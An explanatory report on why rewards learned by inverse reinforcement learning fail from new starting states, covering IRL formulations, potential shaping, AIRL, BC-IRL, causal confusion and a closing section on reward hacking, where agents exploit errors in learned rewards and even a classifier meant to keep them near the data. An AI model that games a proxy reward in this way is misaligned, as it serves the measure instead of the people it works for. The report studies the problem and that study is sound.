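# Why learned reward functions fail from new starting states, and what active querying does about it

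## Rewards, demonstrations and starting states

Reinforcement learning is a way of building agents, which are programs or robots that act step by step. A designer writes a reward function that scores behaviour numerically, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour with the highest total score. Writing the reward function is often the hard part. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a car merging onto a crowded freeway. A designer can reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, but must also add terms for keeping its distance from the car ahead and not cutting in on the car behind, and tune all of them by trial and error. A competent driver could simply demonstrate the merge.

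In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a person demonstrates a task and an algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstration. The function it fits is the *learned reward*. The *true reward*, which the algorithm never observes directly, is the function that expresses what the person wants. An agent that follows the learned reward can reproduce every demonstration and still go wrong from a starting state the demonstrator never used, because it then passes through situations that the demonstrations gave little information about. One remedy is *active querying*, in which the learner chooses which question the person answers next.

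### The decision process

Nearly all of this work rests on one mathematical object, the Markov decision process (MDP). In the definition that Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use, it has these parts:

- a set of **states** s, the situations the agent can be in, and a set of **actions** a;
- the **dynamics** P(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s;
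- the **starting-state distribution** ρ(s), the probability that an episode begins in state s;
- the **reward** R, a number for each step, which may depend on the state, the action and the next state;
- a **discount** γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t, and a **horizon**, the number of steps in an episode, which may be infinite.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Policy, dynamics and starting-state distribution together fix the probability of any trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in an episode:

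p(τ) = ρ(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The *value* of a policy in a state, V^π(s), is the discounted sum of rewards that an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π. Writing V⋆(s) for the highest value that any policy achieves from s, the *regret* of π from a start s₀ is

regret(s₀) = V⋆(s₀) − V^π(s₀),

with both values computed under the true reward. It is the price, in the person's own terms, of having acted on the learned reward. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define regret both from a single start and as an average over ρ. The two can tell very different stories. A start that comes up once in a hundred episodes and costs 50 points adds only half a point to the average.

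Arora and Doshi leave the starting-state distribution ρ out of their definition of an MDP, as do several of the older papers. This does little harm in ordinary planning, because some policy is optimal from every starting state. The omission matters more in IRL, because ρ helps determine which states the demonstrator visits and therefore what the learner observes.

### Two ways to read a demonstration

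To infer a reward from behaviour, a learner must assume how the two are connected. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal. But people make mistakes, and under that assumption a single mistake can rule out the true reward. Two later approaches treat the demonstrator as noisy, and most methods in this field build on one of them.

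The maximum-entropy approach comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each state by a list of features (for a stretch of road, its type, its speed and so on) and take the reward to be a weighted sum of those features, with unknown weights θ. If f(ζ) is the feature total along a path ζ, the path earns θ · f(ζ), and with deterministic dynamics the demonstrator takes it with probability

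P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of the same exponential over all the paths available. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely. A path worth one point more is about 2.7 times as likely, so small mistakes are common and large ones rare. The name comes from the reason for choosing this formula: among all the distributions over paths whose average feature totals match the demonstrations, it is the one that commits itself to the least beyond that.

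To fit θ, the algorithm starts with a guess at the weights, predicts the demonstrator's behaviour under them, and compares the feature totals of that behaviour with those in the demonstrations. It raises the weight of any feature that the demonstrations contain more of than predicted, lowers the others, and repeats until the totals agree. Gleave and Toyer show that, with deterministic dynamics and a single starting state, Z depends on that state. The formula therefore compares a demonstrated path only with other paths from the same state. They also warn against extending the formula to random dynamics by multiplying in the transition probabilities, because this models a demonstrator who takes risks in the hope of lucky outcomes. The "causal entropy" version in their title avoids this by counting only the randomness of the agent's choices, not the randomness of the world.

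In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had taken the other approach. Their learner begins with a prior P(R), its probabilities over candidate reward functions before it has seen anything, and updates them on each observed choice. Let Q⋆(s, a; R) be the value of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards, if R were the reward. After data D, a set of observed state–action pairs (sᵢ, aᵢ), the *posterior* is

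P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × ∏ᵢ [ exp(β Q⋆(sᵢ, aᵢ; R)) / Σₐ exp(β Q⋆(sᵢ, a; R)) ].

β measures how reliable the demonstrator is. At β = 0 the choices are random and the data carry no information; as β grows, the choices approach optimal ones. The formula above follows Bajgar and colleagues in writing out the sum over alternative actions. Ramachandran and Amir folded that sum into a constant, which can mislead anyone implementing the method from their original paper, because the sum changes with R and so affects how the rewards rank.

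Ramachandran and Amir also proved a result that later methods use. If an agent has a posterior over reward functions and no further chance to learn, it minimises its expected loss by following the optimal policy for the average of the candidate rewards, weighted by their posterior probabilities. It therefore does not have to plan for each candidate separately.

The two likelihoods can assign different probabilities even in simple cases. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes between two places, two of which share their first stretch and fork later. The maximum-entropy formula gives each route a third of the probability. The action-by-action likelihood splits the probability evenly at each fork, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. Ziebart and colleagues count this against the Bayesian likelihood, which is fair when the goal is to predict whole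 routes.

The two methods also differ in what they return, which matters more for new starting states. Maximum-entropy IRL in its usual form returns one set of weights, while Bayesian IRL returns a probability distribution over every reward function that fits. A learner needs some such measure of its uncertainty before it can decide what to ask. But Bayesian IRL requires more computation. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated it only in relatively simple environments such as small discrete MDPs, while methods descended from maximum-entropy IRL had scaled to simulated robots with continuous controls.

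### Why a reward was expected to transfer better than a policy

In *behaviour cloning*, a learner skips the reward and fits a policy that does in each state what the demonstrator did there. The argument for learning the reward first dates from the start of the field. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell as calling the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", and Ramachandran and Amir say much the same.

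Arora and Doshi explain that each entry in a policy is right only because of what tends to follow from it. If the wheels slip a little more, some entries become wrong, and nothing in the policy shows which ones or how to correct them. A reward function contains no such assumptions about consequences, so the agent can keep it and plan again. A copied policy also has no entries for states added to the environment, whereas a reward function may only need to be extended. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents IRL as the more generalisable alternative to mimicking actions.

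Ziebart and colleagues showed the idea working on a large road network. They collected over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh and modelled the roads as an MDP with more than 300,000 road segments as states. They fitted a single set of weights to all the trips, although each trip had its own origin and destination. The weights applied to 22 counts, such as miles of each road type and number of hard left turns. When given the origins and destinations of 7,403 trips it had not seen, the model predicted most likely routes that shared 78.8% of their distance with the drivers' routes, compared with 72.4% for a simple fastest-route rule.

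One learned reward worked from many different starting points because routes on unfamiliar streets still involved things that were common in the training trips, such as left turns. The study did not include a copied policy for comparison, so it does not show how much the learned reward improved on copying. It also did not test starting points whose routes include something unlike anything in the training data.

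The argument for transfer assumes that the learner has recovered the right reward. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) pointed out that a reward with extra terms that speed up learning in the training environment may stop producing optimal behaviour once the dynamics change. More generally, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, note that many reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well but lead to different policies in a new environment. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two sources of error for an agent that plans with a transferred reward, its mistakes about the new environment and its mistakes about the reward. Copying the policy avoids neither problem, but a planner that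 competently optimises a mistaken reward can end up far from anything the demonstrator did.

### New starting states and new dynamics

Papers on reward transfer often don't distinguish between the different things "a new environment" can mean. Lazzati and Metelli's notation separates them. Their expert acts in an environment with starting state s₀, dynamics p and discount factor γ, and their learner must act in one with s₀′, p′ and γ′, any of which may differ from the original.

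Much of the recent theory concerns changes in the dynamics. Hao and colleagues allow the dynamics, the discount and the strength of the noise term in the agent's objective to change, as when drivers record demonstrations on a closed test track and the car must then drive on city streets. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier findings that rewards can transfer to different dynamics when the expert has demonstrated the task under sufficiently different dynamics, and it lets the learner pick which dynamics the expert should face next. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) holds the dynamics fixed and changes only the starting-state distribution between training and test, which isolates the problem this report covers. The word "dynamics"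 is not always used consistently. Gleave and Toyer define the starting-state distribution and the transition dynamics separately, but later in the same derivation they group the terms for both under the label "dynamics".

The reason for learning a reward depends on whether the dynamics change or only the starting states do. Suppose a learner had the demonstrator's complete policy, optimal in every state. If the dynamics change, that policy can be wrong everywhere, and only a reward lets the agent work out a new one. If only the starting states change, the complete policy is still optimal and the learner can copy it. Copying fails from new starting states in practice because real demonstrations cover only some states, leaving the learner with nothing to copy in the rest. A learned reward helps to the extent that it leads the agent to act correctly in those uncovered states.

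*Coverage* is the set of states about which the training data carry information. Both kinds of change can take an agent outside it, since slippery wheels can lead to new places just as a new starting point can. Hao and colleagues make coverage a condition of their main method. They compare how often the agent will visit each state and action in the new environment with how often that pair occurs in the original data, and they assume that the ratio never exceeds a fixed number. If the agent visits a state that is missing from the data, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. Good results under changed dynamics are therefore not evidence about new starting states, unless the new starts lead through states that the data cover.

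### A map with two starts

A very small map is enough to show the problem, and the calculations in later sections use the same map. It has two starting cells, A and B, one goal, and one cell of special interest, T. Moves always succeed, every corridor runs one way, and the corridors from A and B meet only at the goal.

| Start | Route | Steps to the goal | Crosses T? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the only route | 3 | no |
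| B | short route | 2 | yes |
| B | long route | 4 | no |

An episode ends at the goal, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). Reaching the goal pays 10 and each step costs 1. The learner knows all of this. It also knows that one of two reward functions is the true one, and they differ in a single number:

- under **H1**, crossing T costs 10, on top of the cost of the step;
- under **H2**, crossing T costs nothing extra.

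T might be a newly seeded lawn or paving, and the person knows which. Every demonstration starts at A, so the training distribution ρ puts probability 1 on A. The agent will later have to start at B, with the same dynamics, and the only decision on the map is at B.

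## Why demonstrations do not settle the reward in states they never reach

An agent with the true reward could start in any state, plan, and do as well as possible, because some policy is optimal from every state at once. So if an agent fails when only the starting states have changed, its learned reward was already wrong or unhelpful in states that the demonstrations did not cover, and the new start has led the agent into those states.

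On the map with two starts, the routes have these returns:

| Start and route | Return under H1 | Return under H2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, the only route | 7 | 7 |
| B, short route across T | −2 | 8 |
| B, long route | 6 | 6 |

A learner that chooses H2 sends the agent along the short route from B. If H1 is the true reward, the agent earns −2 instead of 6, a regret of 8. If the learner chooses H1 when H2 is true, the agent earns 6 instead of 8, a regret of only 2. From A the regret is 0 in both cases, so a test that starts every episode at A cannot reveal the error.

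A Bayesian learner cannot tell the two rewards apart either. The demonstrator has only one route from A and takes it with probability 1 under both rewards, so the posterior stays equal to the prior however many demonstrations the learner sees. Suppose the prior gives the two rewards equal probability. Under Ramachandran and Amir's result, the learner should plan for the average of the two, in which crossing T reduces the return by 5. The short route is then worth 3 and the long one 6, so the agent takes the long route, which is safer. It does so only because of the prior. A learner whose prior gave H1 less than a 20% chance would take the short route, and no demonstration from A could correct it.

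### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a way to change a reward function without changing the optimal policy. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its *potential*. Then add to the reward for each step the discounted potential of the state it leads to, minus the potential of the state it leaves:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

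Designers use potential shaping to speed up learning, for instance with a potential that rises as the agent gets closer to the goal. It is a problem for IRL because the original reward R and the shaped reward R′ produce the same behaviour, so no demonstration can distinguish them.

The behaviour stays the same because the extra terms change the return from s₀ by the same amount whatever the agent does. Over an episode s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once at the same discount, so the extra terms sum to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). A terminal state has potential zero by convention, which leaves −Φ(s₀).

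The shift depends on the starting state, but it is the same for every route from that state. If Φ(B) = 3, the two routes from B are worth 5 and 3 under H2 instead of 8 and 6, so the shorter route is still better by 2. Potential shaping therefore cannot explain a failure in which only the starting states changed.

Potential shaping can explain a failure when the dynamics change, but only for some forms of reward. If the reward function takes the actual next state as an input, shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) restates the original result that potential shaping is the only additive change to a reward that does this. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the problem that arises when the learned reward depends only on the state and action. The shaping term then uses the potential of the state the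 action led to during training, even if the action now leads to a different one.

Suppose a robot stands in a doorway with potential 0, and stepping east takes it into a room with potential 5. The learned reward is shaped, so its value for stepping east is 4, the true −1 for the step plus the 5 for the room. If someone then shuts the door, stepping east leaves the robot where it was, but the learned reward is still 4 each time. The best policy under that reward is to walk into the door until the episode ends. A reward calculated from the robot's actual next state would have been −1.

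*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies another way a reward can change without affecting behaviour. Suppose an icy road sends a car left half the time and right half the time. A reward of +10 for sliding left and −10 for sliding right averages to zero, so it has no effect on behaviour. If new tyres change the odds, the reward no longer averages to zero and can affect behaviour. Such changes to the reward are also harmless while the dynamics stay fixed. But the paper proves that, when rewards depend on the next state, these changes can give the learned reward any average value wherever the new dynamics differ from the old.

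Demonstrations in a second environment can remove the ambiguity that shaping causes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that a noisy expert reveals its reward up to a constant if it acts on that reward under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition for two experts. But Villin and colleagues note that these results require ergodic dynamics, which roughly means that the agent can get from any state to any other. The map doesn't meet this requirement because no path leads from A to T.

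### Rewards in states the demonstrator never visits

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a learner knew the noisy demonstrator's action probabilities in every state, it could determine the reward except for the two changes just described, potential shaping and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes. Neither change affects the optimal policy while the dynamics stay the same, so the learner could start its agent in any state.

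A real learner sees trajectories, which show the policy only in the states they pass through. This leaves a further ambiguity, because even unlimited trajectories from a noisy demonstrator do not determine the reward on any *unreachable* transition, meaning one that no sequence of actions can lead to from the starting states used in training. The learner can assign T a reward of −10, 0 or +1,000, and all three fit the demonstrations from A equally well.

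States that the demonstrator could have reached but avoided are different, because avoiding them is evidence about their reward. Add to the map a detour from A that takes 5 steps and crosses T. The detour is worth −5 under H1 and 5 under H2, and the usual route is worth 7, so a demonstrator who never errs takes the usual route under both hypotheses. Her choice rules out a bonus of more than 2 for crossing T, since that would have made the detour better. But the decision at B depends on whether the penalty for crossing T is more than 2, and her choice doesn't settle that. This matches the general result of Skalse and colleagues that an optimal demonstrator's trajectories limit the reward in reachable but unvisited states but still allow it to vary greatly.

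A noisy demonstrator reveals more, because she makes a mistake less often when it loses more reward. Under the maximum-entropy formula, she would take the detour about 12% of the time if H2 were true and about six times in a million if H1 were. Twenty demonstrations without a detour are therefore about 13 times as probable under H1 as under H2. If the two hypotheses started out equally likely, those demonstrations would raise the probability of H1 to 93%. So further demonstrations from A can help identify the reward in a state that is reachable from A, but they can also mislead. Someone who takes the usual route out of habit, and has never thought about the detour, would produce the same twenty demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results assume the data come from the process that the learner models, and that human demonstrations rarely fit either the optimal or the noisy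 model exactly.

Villin and colleagues reach a similar division by a different method. They examine how sharply the best value the noisy expert can achieve curves as the reward parameters change. A few demonstrations are enough to estimate a parameter when the curvature is strong, but no number of trajectories from that environment can estimate it when the curvature is zero. They attribute zero curvature to potential shaping and rewards at unreachable states. On the map, the value from A does not depend on the cost of T, so its curvature in that direction is zero.

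Their bound on the regret in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other is a fixed bias, which depends on how much the new environment relies on parts of the reward that none of the training environments reveal. They count the starting-state distribution as part of the dynamics, so the bound also covers a change of starts alone. The bound assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the learner knows the expert's noise level. Their experiments changed the transitions in random MDPs with 20 states. The more the environments differed, the higher the error at which IRL from a single environment stopped improving.

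The learner still has to assign some reward to states it has no data on. Skalse and colleagues observe that when the reachable states differ greatly between training and use, the result depends mostly on the method's *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to prefer some functions that fit the data over others. For example, if T shares a feature with cells on the route from A, a linear learner applies that feature's weight to T, whether or not the feature was the reason for the reward.

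Switching from demonstrations to another kind of data does not by itself determine the reward in states the demonstrations never reach. Suppose a person compares pairs of trajectories and makes more mistakes the closer the two are in value. Skalse and colleagues show that if every trajectory begins in a training start state, even unlimited comparisons do not determine the reward on transitions that cannot be reached from those states. If the person can compare trajectory fragments that begin anywhere, the only rewards left undetermined are those on transitions that the dynamics make impossible. The person and the form of the question are the same in both cases, so the improvement comes from where the fragments begin.

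### What adversarial IRL guarantees

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to address the ambiguity from shaping. AIRL alternates between training two models. A *discriminator* learns to distinguish steps in the demonstrations from steps taken by the current policy. The policy then trains on a reward that rises as its steps become harder to distinguish from the demonstrator's.

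When the two are indistinguishable, the discriminator's internal score f for a step equals the *advantage* of the action, the amount by which its value differs from the value of the state. That is a valid reward in the training environment, but a poor one elsewhere, because it scores each action by what the demonstrator would have done under the old dynamics. AIRL therefore splits the score into two learned functions:

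f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The terms in h have the form of a potential, so they can absorb the shaping. The function g depends only on the state, and the designer carries it over to a new environment as the reward.

In a deterministic environment whose true reward depends only on the state, g at the optimum equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the optimal value function plus a constant. A more general theorem covers random dynamics. It assumes that the true and learned rewards depend only on the state, that the two rewards give the same action values apart from a term f(s) that does not depend on the action, and that the dynamics are *decomposable*. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, and the dynamics are decomposable if chains of these links connect every state to every other.

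In the proof, any difference between the learned and true rewards must equal γ times the average of f over the next state, minus f(s). Because the rewards ignore the action, this average cannot change with the action, so all the states that can follow s must have the same f. Chains of such states link the whole environment, so f is constant and the two rewards differ only by a constant.

Two later papers dispute the decomposability condition. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes cases that satisfy it but still leave f free to vary. The paper instead requires that P − I, where P is the transition matrix, have rank one less than the number of states. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also call decomposability overly idealised and derive a necessary and sufficient condition from the rank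 of the same matrix. They attribute AIRL's limits in transfer to variance in policy training, not to the framework.

The theorem also requires the action values to match in every state, and this is the premise to worry about with a new starting state. Both versions of the decomposability condition concern how the states connect, so a designer could satisfy either without having data on all of them. For instance, if every cell on the map has a "wait" action, each cell can lead to itself or to the next one, the corridors from A and B join at the goal, and the dynamics are decomposable. The demonstrations from A still never visit T, and they cannot establish that the action values match in every state, including B. The theorem guarantees that a match in all states extends to all dynamics, but it gives no way to extend a match in some states to the rest.

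The constant in "up to a constant" can also matter. Adding the same number to every step doesn't affect the choice of route when all episodes have the same length or never end, but on the map they end at the goal, so the number is added more times on a longer route. If the learned reward is H2 plus 2 per step, the short route from B is worth 12 and the long one 14, so the constant reverses the choice.

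AIRL's transfer tests changed the dynamics. In one, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the experimenters then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130.3, averaged over five runs, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. A policy copied from the intact ant scored −58.8. In another test, the experimenters moved a wall in a small maze so that the agent had to go round it on the right instead of the left. No demonstrator had taken this path, but the state-only reward consistently led the agent to the goal. However, the right-hand side contained nothing that the person cared about, so a learner could ignore it without doing worse.

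### Rewards that peak on the demonstrations

Even when a good reward fits the demonstrations, the fitting method may choose a bad one. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) traces one such failure to the maximum-entropy objective, which AIRL also uses. To make the demonstrations probable, the algorithm raises the reward along them and lowers it along whatever else the policy does. This did little harm in the taxi study, because a higher weight on one type of road applies to that type throughout the city. A neural network that takes raw coordinates has no such constraint, so it can assign high reward along the demonstrated paths and a low, flat reward everywhere else.

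Szot and colleagues plotted the reward that AIRL learned on a simple task, in which a point moves on a plane towards a goal at the centre. The four demonstrations started at the four corners. The learned reward looked like an X, high along the four paths and uniformly low between them. A reward that increased steadily towards the centre would have fit the same demonstrations, and would also have guided an agent between the paths to the goal.

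Their remedy, BC-IRL, keeps the demonstrations and changes how the algorithm judges a reward. Each round has these steps:

1. The policy takes one or more training steps on the current reward, using what it has met while exploring.
2. The algorithm runs the updated policy on states from the demonstrations and measures the squared difference between its actions and the demonstrator's.
3. It differentiates that error back through the policy's training step, to find how a small change in the reward would have altered the policy, and adjusts the reward to reduce the error.

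Raising the reward on demonstrated states thus helps only if a policy that learns from it acts more like the demonstrator. Because the policy explores, training also adjusts the reward in states that no demonstration visited. The version Szot and colleagues tested uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training method, with one policy step per reward update and a reward that depends only on the state.

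On the point task, each learned reward was frozen and used to train a new policy from starting positions that did not overlap with those of the demonstrations. After five million steps, the BC-IRL policy ended at an average squared distance of 0.04 from the goal, compared with 0.36 for exact maximum-entropy IRL, 0.53 for AIRL, and 1.04 and 1.60 for two other maximum-entropy methods. These are averages over three runs. Results for exact maximum-entropy IRL and AIRL varied widely between runs, with standard errors (0.62 and 0.78) larger than their averages.

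When Szot and colleagues trained AIRL's policy for 15 million steps, it reached 0.08. The learned reward already peaked close to the goal, and the agent found that peak with enough exploration. An agent can therefore fail from a new start for two reasons. The best policy under the learned reward may be wrong, as it is at B for a learner that believes H2 when H1 is true. Or the best policy may be right, but the reward gives the training algorithm too little guidance to find it. Much of the gap on this task came from the second problem, and a longer search or a better planner narrows it. The map example has the first problem, so a better planner would only find the route across T sooner.

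The larger experiment used a simulated robot arm that had to bring its hand within 10 cm of a goal point. The goals in the 100 demonstrations lay in a cube with 20 cm sides, and the test goals came from larger cubes. A goal that changes between episodes can be treated as part of the state, so a new goal amounts to a new starting state. The table gives success rates over three runs. The two reward columns are for new policies trained in the test setting, and the last column is for a behaviour-cloned policy with no further training.

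| Goals drawn from | BC-IRL reward | AIRL reward | Copied policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm cube | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 40 cm cube | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| 55 cm cube | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 55 cm cube, training region excluded | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

The original cube has an eighth of the volume of the 40 cm cube and about a twentieth of the volume of the 55 cm one. AIRL's reward did far better than the copied policy in the 40 cm cube but no better in the 55 cm cube, even though only using the reward involved fresh training. This limits the old argument that rewards transfer better than policies. In this experiment, AIRL's reward transferred better near the demonstrations but lost that advantage when most goals lay well outside them.

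Extra demonstrations from the same cube did not restore the success rate. On the 55 cm cube, it was 42% with AIRL's reward learned from 5 demonstrations, 48% with 25, 40% with 50 and 38% with 100. With BC-IRL's reward, it rose from 69% with 5 demonstrations to 76% with 100, a difference well within the spread between runs.

Other results are less favourable to BC-IRL. With an obstacle between the starting positions and the goal, its average distance to the goal from new starts was 0.79 (standard error 0.65), close to the 0.83 for exact maximum-entropy IRL. A hand-written reward for getting closer to the goal did better on that task than BC-IRL's learned reward. On a three-fingered robot, BC-IRL's distance to the goal from new starts was about half of AIRL's (0.006 against 0.012, over five runs). But BC-IRL was also ahead from the original starts, 0.002 against 0.007, so most of its lead was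 not specific to new starts.

The method must also differentiate through the policy update, so it cannot be used with popular value-based training algorithms such as soft actor-critic. It is sensitive to settings as well. On the arm task in its original cube, raising the policy's learning rate tenfold cut the success rate from 100% to 28%. All the experiments were in simulation.

All of these tasks involved reaching a point, and the person wanted the same thing in the new region as in the old one. BC-IRL did well where smoothly continuing the demonstrated pattern was correct, but it has no more information about T than AIRL does. With demonstrations only from A, its error measures how well the policy matches the demonstrator on the corridor from A, which is the same whether the learned reward for crossing T is −10 or 0.

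## How a proxy reward comes apart from the intended goal

When a learner estimates the reward of an unvisited state from the features it shares with familiar states, it may rely on the wrong feature. If two features always occur together in training, the data can't show which one the person cares about. A learner that assigns reward to the wrong one has learned a *proxy reward*, which produces good behaviour until a new starting point leads to a state with only one of the two features.

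One addition to the map with two starts shows this. Let H1 be true, so that crossing T costs 10, and let T be a newly seeded lawn that is still bare earth. Near A there is now also a shortcut across an old lawn, which the person avoids for the same reason: she wants to protect planted ground. The learner describes each cell by two features and takes the cost of crossing it to be a weighted sum:

cost = w₁ × planted + w₂ × green.

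The old lawn scores 1 on both features, planted and green, while T scores 1 for planted and 0 for green. Suppose the data from A establish that crossing the old lawn carries a penalty of 10. The two weights must then sum to 10, but the data don't determine how that total is split between them.

| w₁ (planted) | w₂ (green) | Learned cost of the old lawn | Learned cost of T | Route from B | Regret |
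|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | long | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | long | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 | short, across T | 8 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | short, across T | 8 |

All four rows fit the data from A equally well, so the choice among them depends on the fitting method. A method that keeps the sum of the squared weights small picks 5 and 5, and the agent happens to be safe. Suppose the robot's camera instead reports greenness on a scale from 0 to 3. The same method then picks weights of 1 and 3. The penalty for the old lawn is still 10 (1 × 1 + 3 × 3), but the penalty for T is only 1, so the agent walks across it. Whether the agent damages the new lawn therefore depends on the camera's units, which don't matter to the person.

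More demonstrations from A would only give the same equation again. One reliable fact about the penalty for a cell that is planted but not green, or green but not planted, would determine both weights. Keeping a posterior over the weights, instead of a single fitted pair, could at least show that the penalty for T was uncertain.

Machine-learning researchers call a model's reliance on such accidental correlations *causal confusion*. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" when this happens in a learned reward.

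### What learned rewards latch on to

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied the problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using comparisons of trajectories instead of demonstrations. Their algorithm fits a reward that tends to score preferred trajectories higher. The tasks were simulated and their true rewards known, so a program could pick the preferred trajectory in each pair. It compared every pair among 324 trajectories, ranging from expert to random, for a total of 52,326 comparisons. The researchers then trained a new policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward. The success rates are averages over three runs.

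| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with a two-jointed arm | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, most trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward rose as the spoon moved backwards towards the mouth, which fitted the data, but it kept rising after the spoon passed the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon behind the person's head. In the reaching task, fast-moving joints were slightly more common in good states than in others. The learned reward gave speed a small positive weight, so the agent folded its arm and spun. In the scratching task, the learned reward put too much weight on the commands to two joints, so the robot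 turned the last section of its arm in circles.

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time:

- **Irrelevant features.** The more of these they removed from the reaching task, the better the policy did. Removing them did not help with feeding, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward also uses.
- **Errors in the answers.** Performance fell sharply when the simulated person made occasional mistakes, although accuracy on unseen comparisons stayed high. In one experiment just under 3% of the answers were wrong.
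- **Hidden features.** When the feeding reward could not take the food particles as an input, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy with the same limited view reached 99.0% when it trained on the true reward, so the agent could manage without seeing the food but the reward could not.
- **Amount of data.** Going from 780 comparisons to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 5.7% to 60.3%, but at scratching only from 0 to 1.3%. Scratching improved greatly once the reward had a ready-made input for whether a scratch had occurred.

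Larger reward networks did not reliably help. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse policies than models with 98.5%. Held-out comparisons come from the same pool of trajectories as the training data, so they contain the same accidental correlations.

### How optimisation finds the errors

*Reward hacking* means scoring high on a learned or proxy reward through behaviour the person does not want. An optimiser tends towards it even if the errors in the reward are random. It can happen without a new starting state, because training the policy can itself lead the agent to states not covered by the comparisons used to learn the reward.

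Suppose 100 routes are equally good, and the learned reward misjudges each by an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the highest score will be about 2.5 points too high. With 1,000 routes, it will be about 3.2 points too high. Searching more routes therefore tends to find larger errors, which raise the highest score even though the chosen route is no better.

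A small error in a reward weight can have a large effect, because the agent can increase the feature that the weight applies to. Suppose a reward wrongly adds 0.1 per unit of speed. For two trajectories whose speeds differ by 1, the error changes the difference in reward by only 0.1, which is too little to show up in most comparisons. But an agent that learns to spin at a speed of 100 gets 10 from the same error.

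Which of two learned rewards is closer to the true reward can depend on the states where they are compared. Tien and colleagues measured how far learned rewards were from the true reward with EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores differences such as potential shaping. A reward learned from noisy answers was closer to the true reward than one learned from perfect answers on the states in the comparisons for the feeding task (0.136 against 0.165), but further away on the states that the trained policies visited (0.164 against 0.130).

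One attempt to keep the agent near the data made its performance worse. The experimenters trained a classifier to recognise unfamiliar states and subtracted a penalty based on its output from the reward, but the agent found behaviour that exploited the classifier's errors as well.

Collecting new answers during training didn't solve the problem either. In each round of another experiment, the program compared ten new trajectories from the latest policy with each other and with all the old ones, added the answers to the data, and updated the reward and policy. After 50 rounds, the reward was still accurate on test comparisons, but the policy was still poor. This is evidence against the idea that labelling whatever the agent does is enough. Because the program labelled every pair, the experiment didn't test whether well-chosen questions would help.

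Hand-written rewards fail in the same way in situations the designer did not foresee, which is the problem inverse reward design addresses. The reward models used to train language models also fail in this way.

### When the reward is right and the agent pursues something else

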